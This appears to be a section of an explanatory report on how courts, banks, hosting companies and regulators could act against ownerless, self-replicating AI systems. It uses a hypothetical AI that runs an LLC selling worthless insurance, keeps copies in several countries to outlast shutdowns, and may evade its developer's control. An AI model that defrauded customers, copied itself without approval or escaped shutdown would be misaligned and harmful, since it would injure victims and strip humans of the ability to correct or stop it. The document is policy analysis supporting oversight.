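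Legal alignment is especially useful for ownerless systems because the restraint is part of the software and remains after the owner dies. A system that reliably obeyed court orders would shut down if a judge ordered it to, even if nobody could find its servers. But whoever has the weights can retrain the system to ignore the law, and a system that changes its own instructions may lose the restraint by accident.

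Even if an AI system obeyed every law, that would not restore human control over it. If Bayern is right, the system could lawfully run an LLC without members for decades, pay its taxes and never give a court a reason to intervene. Kolt also argues that AI agents will increasingly help to write, interpret and enforce the law, so they may influence the rules that are supposed to bind them.

### Enforcement when there is no owner

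Suppose an AI system runs a zero-member LLC with $300,000 in a bank account and $100,000 in bitcoin. It rents servers in two countries and has sold worthless insurance policies to 5,000 people. The LLC has no human owner, but courts and businesses can still do a lot about it.

The first problem is giving notice of a lawsuit. An unregistered system has no registered agent to accept legal papers, as an LLC does. When the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO in 2022, it delivered the papers through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. A federal judge accepted this as adequate notice. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down. Ooki DAO had human token holders, so the case is only a partial precedent for software that nobody owns.

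The next step is to ask a court for an **asset freeze**, which forbids the company to spend or transfer its property and binds its bank once the bank knows about the order. Because software can empty an account in seconds, the claimant would ask for the freeze before the company learned of the lawsuit.

English courts can freeze assets to protect an ordinary claim for damages. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot do this before judgment. State laws on attaching property provide exceptions, and government agencies have wider powers in fraud cases. The defrauded customers might therefore do better to alert the authorities than to sue.

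The court can also order **receivership**, which, unlike a freeze, puts a person in charge of the company. The receiver takes control of the company's property and reports back to the court. They would replace the AI manager and become the first human with authority over the company since its founder left. They could take over the bank account, cancel contracts, and have the hosting company save a copy of the software as evidence and then shut the software down. The bitcoin is harder to recover because the receiver needs the secret key that controls it. If only the software has the key, switching the servers off too early could make the bitcoin unrecoverable.

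**Dissolution** ends the company. It suits an emancipated system well because it removes the system's legal capacity, but it does not delete the software or compensate the customers. Someone must still collect the company's assets and pay its creditors, so a court would usually want to appoint a receiver first.

**Refusal of service** can be quicker, because a bank can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, require banks to check who controls their customers. If a bank cannot identify a human who ultimately owns or controls a company, it must identify the human who is the company's senior manager. A company whose only manager is an AI system has neither, so the standards already give banks a reason to refuse it. Hoel and Aguirre suggest updating them to cut AI-run companies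 off from banks.

Hosting companies may matter more than banks, since an AI system can hold money without a bank but cannot run without a computer. They can cut off customers who break their terms or don't pay, but they generally have no duty like a bank's to check identities. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Wider checks would make it harder for an ownerless system to rent servers, but they would reduce everyone else's privacy somewhat and would not stop copies running on hacked machines.

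Both kinds of refusal depend on private businesses making good judgments. A bank that fears a fine may close the accounts of lawful companies that merely use a lot of AI, so customers need a way to appeal.

### Arresting ships and software

Maritime law has dealt with missing owners for centuries. A ship can cause great damage in a port and leave the next day, while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind several shell companies. Claimants therefore have the option of an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing, which typically works like this:

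1. Someone with a claim, such as the owner of a damaged pier, sues the ship itself.
2. The court issues a warrant, and an officer takes custody of the ship while it is in port.
3. The owner may appear and free the ship by providing security, such as a guarantee that covers the claim.
4. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

The third step explains much of the procedure's success. An owner who would ignore a letter from a foreign court will often send a lawyer to recover a ship worth $30 million.

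Leibo and colleagues propose that courts could use a similar procedure to seize an ownerless AI system's money or arrest its software. For this to work, the system would need a stable identity, which could come from an official register or a cryptographic address (a code that only the holder of a secret key can use).

The comparison with arresting a ship works well for money. If the system has $400,000, the court can distribute it to the victims without finding an owner. Seizing software is less useful than seizing a ship, which is valuable and exists in only one place. Few people would pay for a copy of weights that anyone may download, and the system could keep running elsewhere. There is also no owner to provide security for the software's release. Arresting software would therefore mainly serve to stop that copy and preserve evidence.

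Courts could do this without creating a new kind of personhood, since the US government already brings *in rem* cases against property on land, including digital money. In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, filed in 2020, the defendant was bitcoin from an online drug market called Silk Road. The government had obtained the coins from a hacker who agreed to surrender them. An AI system might not agree to hand over its bitcoin, and a court order cannot move bitcoin without the key.

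Personhood might still make the seizure process fairer by letting the system defend itself. But a court could get some of the same benefit by appointing a lawyer to argue against the seizure, as courts sometimes do when one side has no representative.

### Copies in several countries

A court's power over property usually ends at the border. If the insurance seller has copies in five countries and four of those countries shut down the copies there at once, the fifth copy can continue and may be able to start new copies in the other four. The fifth country's government may be slow to act, lack a suitable law, or want the fees that such companies bring.

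The four countries would still deprive the system of its local bank accounts, its servers and probably most of its customers there. A copy that can no longer earn enough to pay for its computing will stop even if no one finds it. The remaining danger comes from copies that do not need customers because they have savings or stolen computing power.

Action against malicious software offers a precedent. In a case the US Justice Department announced in January 2024, a court authorised the FBI to delete malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that hackers working for China had taken over. The FBI could do this without arresting the hackers or first asking the routers' owners. A court could authorise a similar operation against small AI systems on household devices, but the FBI would first need a reliable way to remove them, and the order would not cover devices in other countries.

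Governments cooperate, but often slowly. More than 70 countries have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, which lets them ask one another to preserve computer data quickly and maintains contacts who are available at any hour. Switching off a server, however, normally requires an order under local law. Benedict argues that enforcement will need common standards and countries that recognise one another's decisions. For copies of an AI system that can move in hours, an agreement to pause suspect systems first and hold the hearing afterwards would probably be more useful than a faster way to enforce final judgments.

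### Limits on self-replication

It is easier to limit self-replication before a model is released than to chase its copies afterwards. The main rules here apply to developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own limits and no longer treat replication alone as a trigger for safeguards. Hacking can still require safeguards under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, so they might apply to a model that spreads by breaking into computers but not to one that spreads by renting servers.

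The introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it must examine the risk of humans losing control of a model, and the code lists self-replication as one possible source of that risk. The code does not ban models that can replicate. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the EU's AI Office can question those criteria.

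California's SB 53 takes a similar approach without using the word. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. An escaped copy of a model could count as such a risk, but only if it contributed to harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

International statements are more strongly worded but create no legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems that replicate without explicit human approval. A group of Chinese and Western scientists had gone further in Beijing that March, agreeing that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organisations called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of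 2026, with self-replication as one suggested example. Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

The difference between the Seoul and Beijing wording matters for enforcement. A rule against unauthorised copying would let developers release a model that could copy itself and would apply only once it did so without authorisation, whereas a rule against the ability to copy would require developers to test the model before release and withhold it if it could copy itself. The Fudan and Palisade experiments suggest that some downloadable models would already violate the second rule, and no government can recall them.
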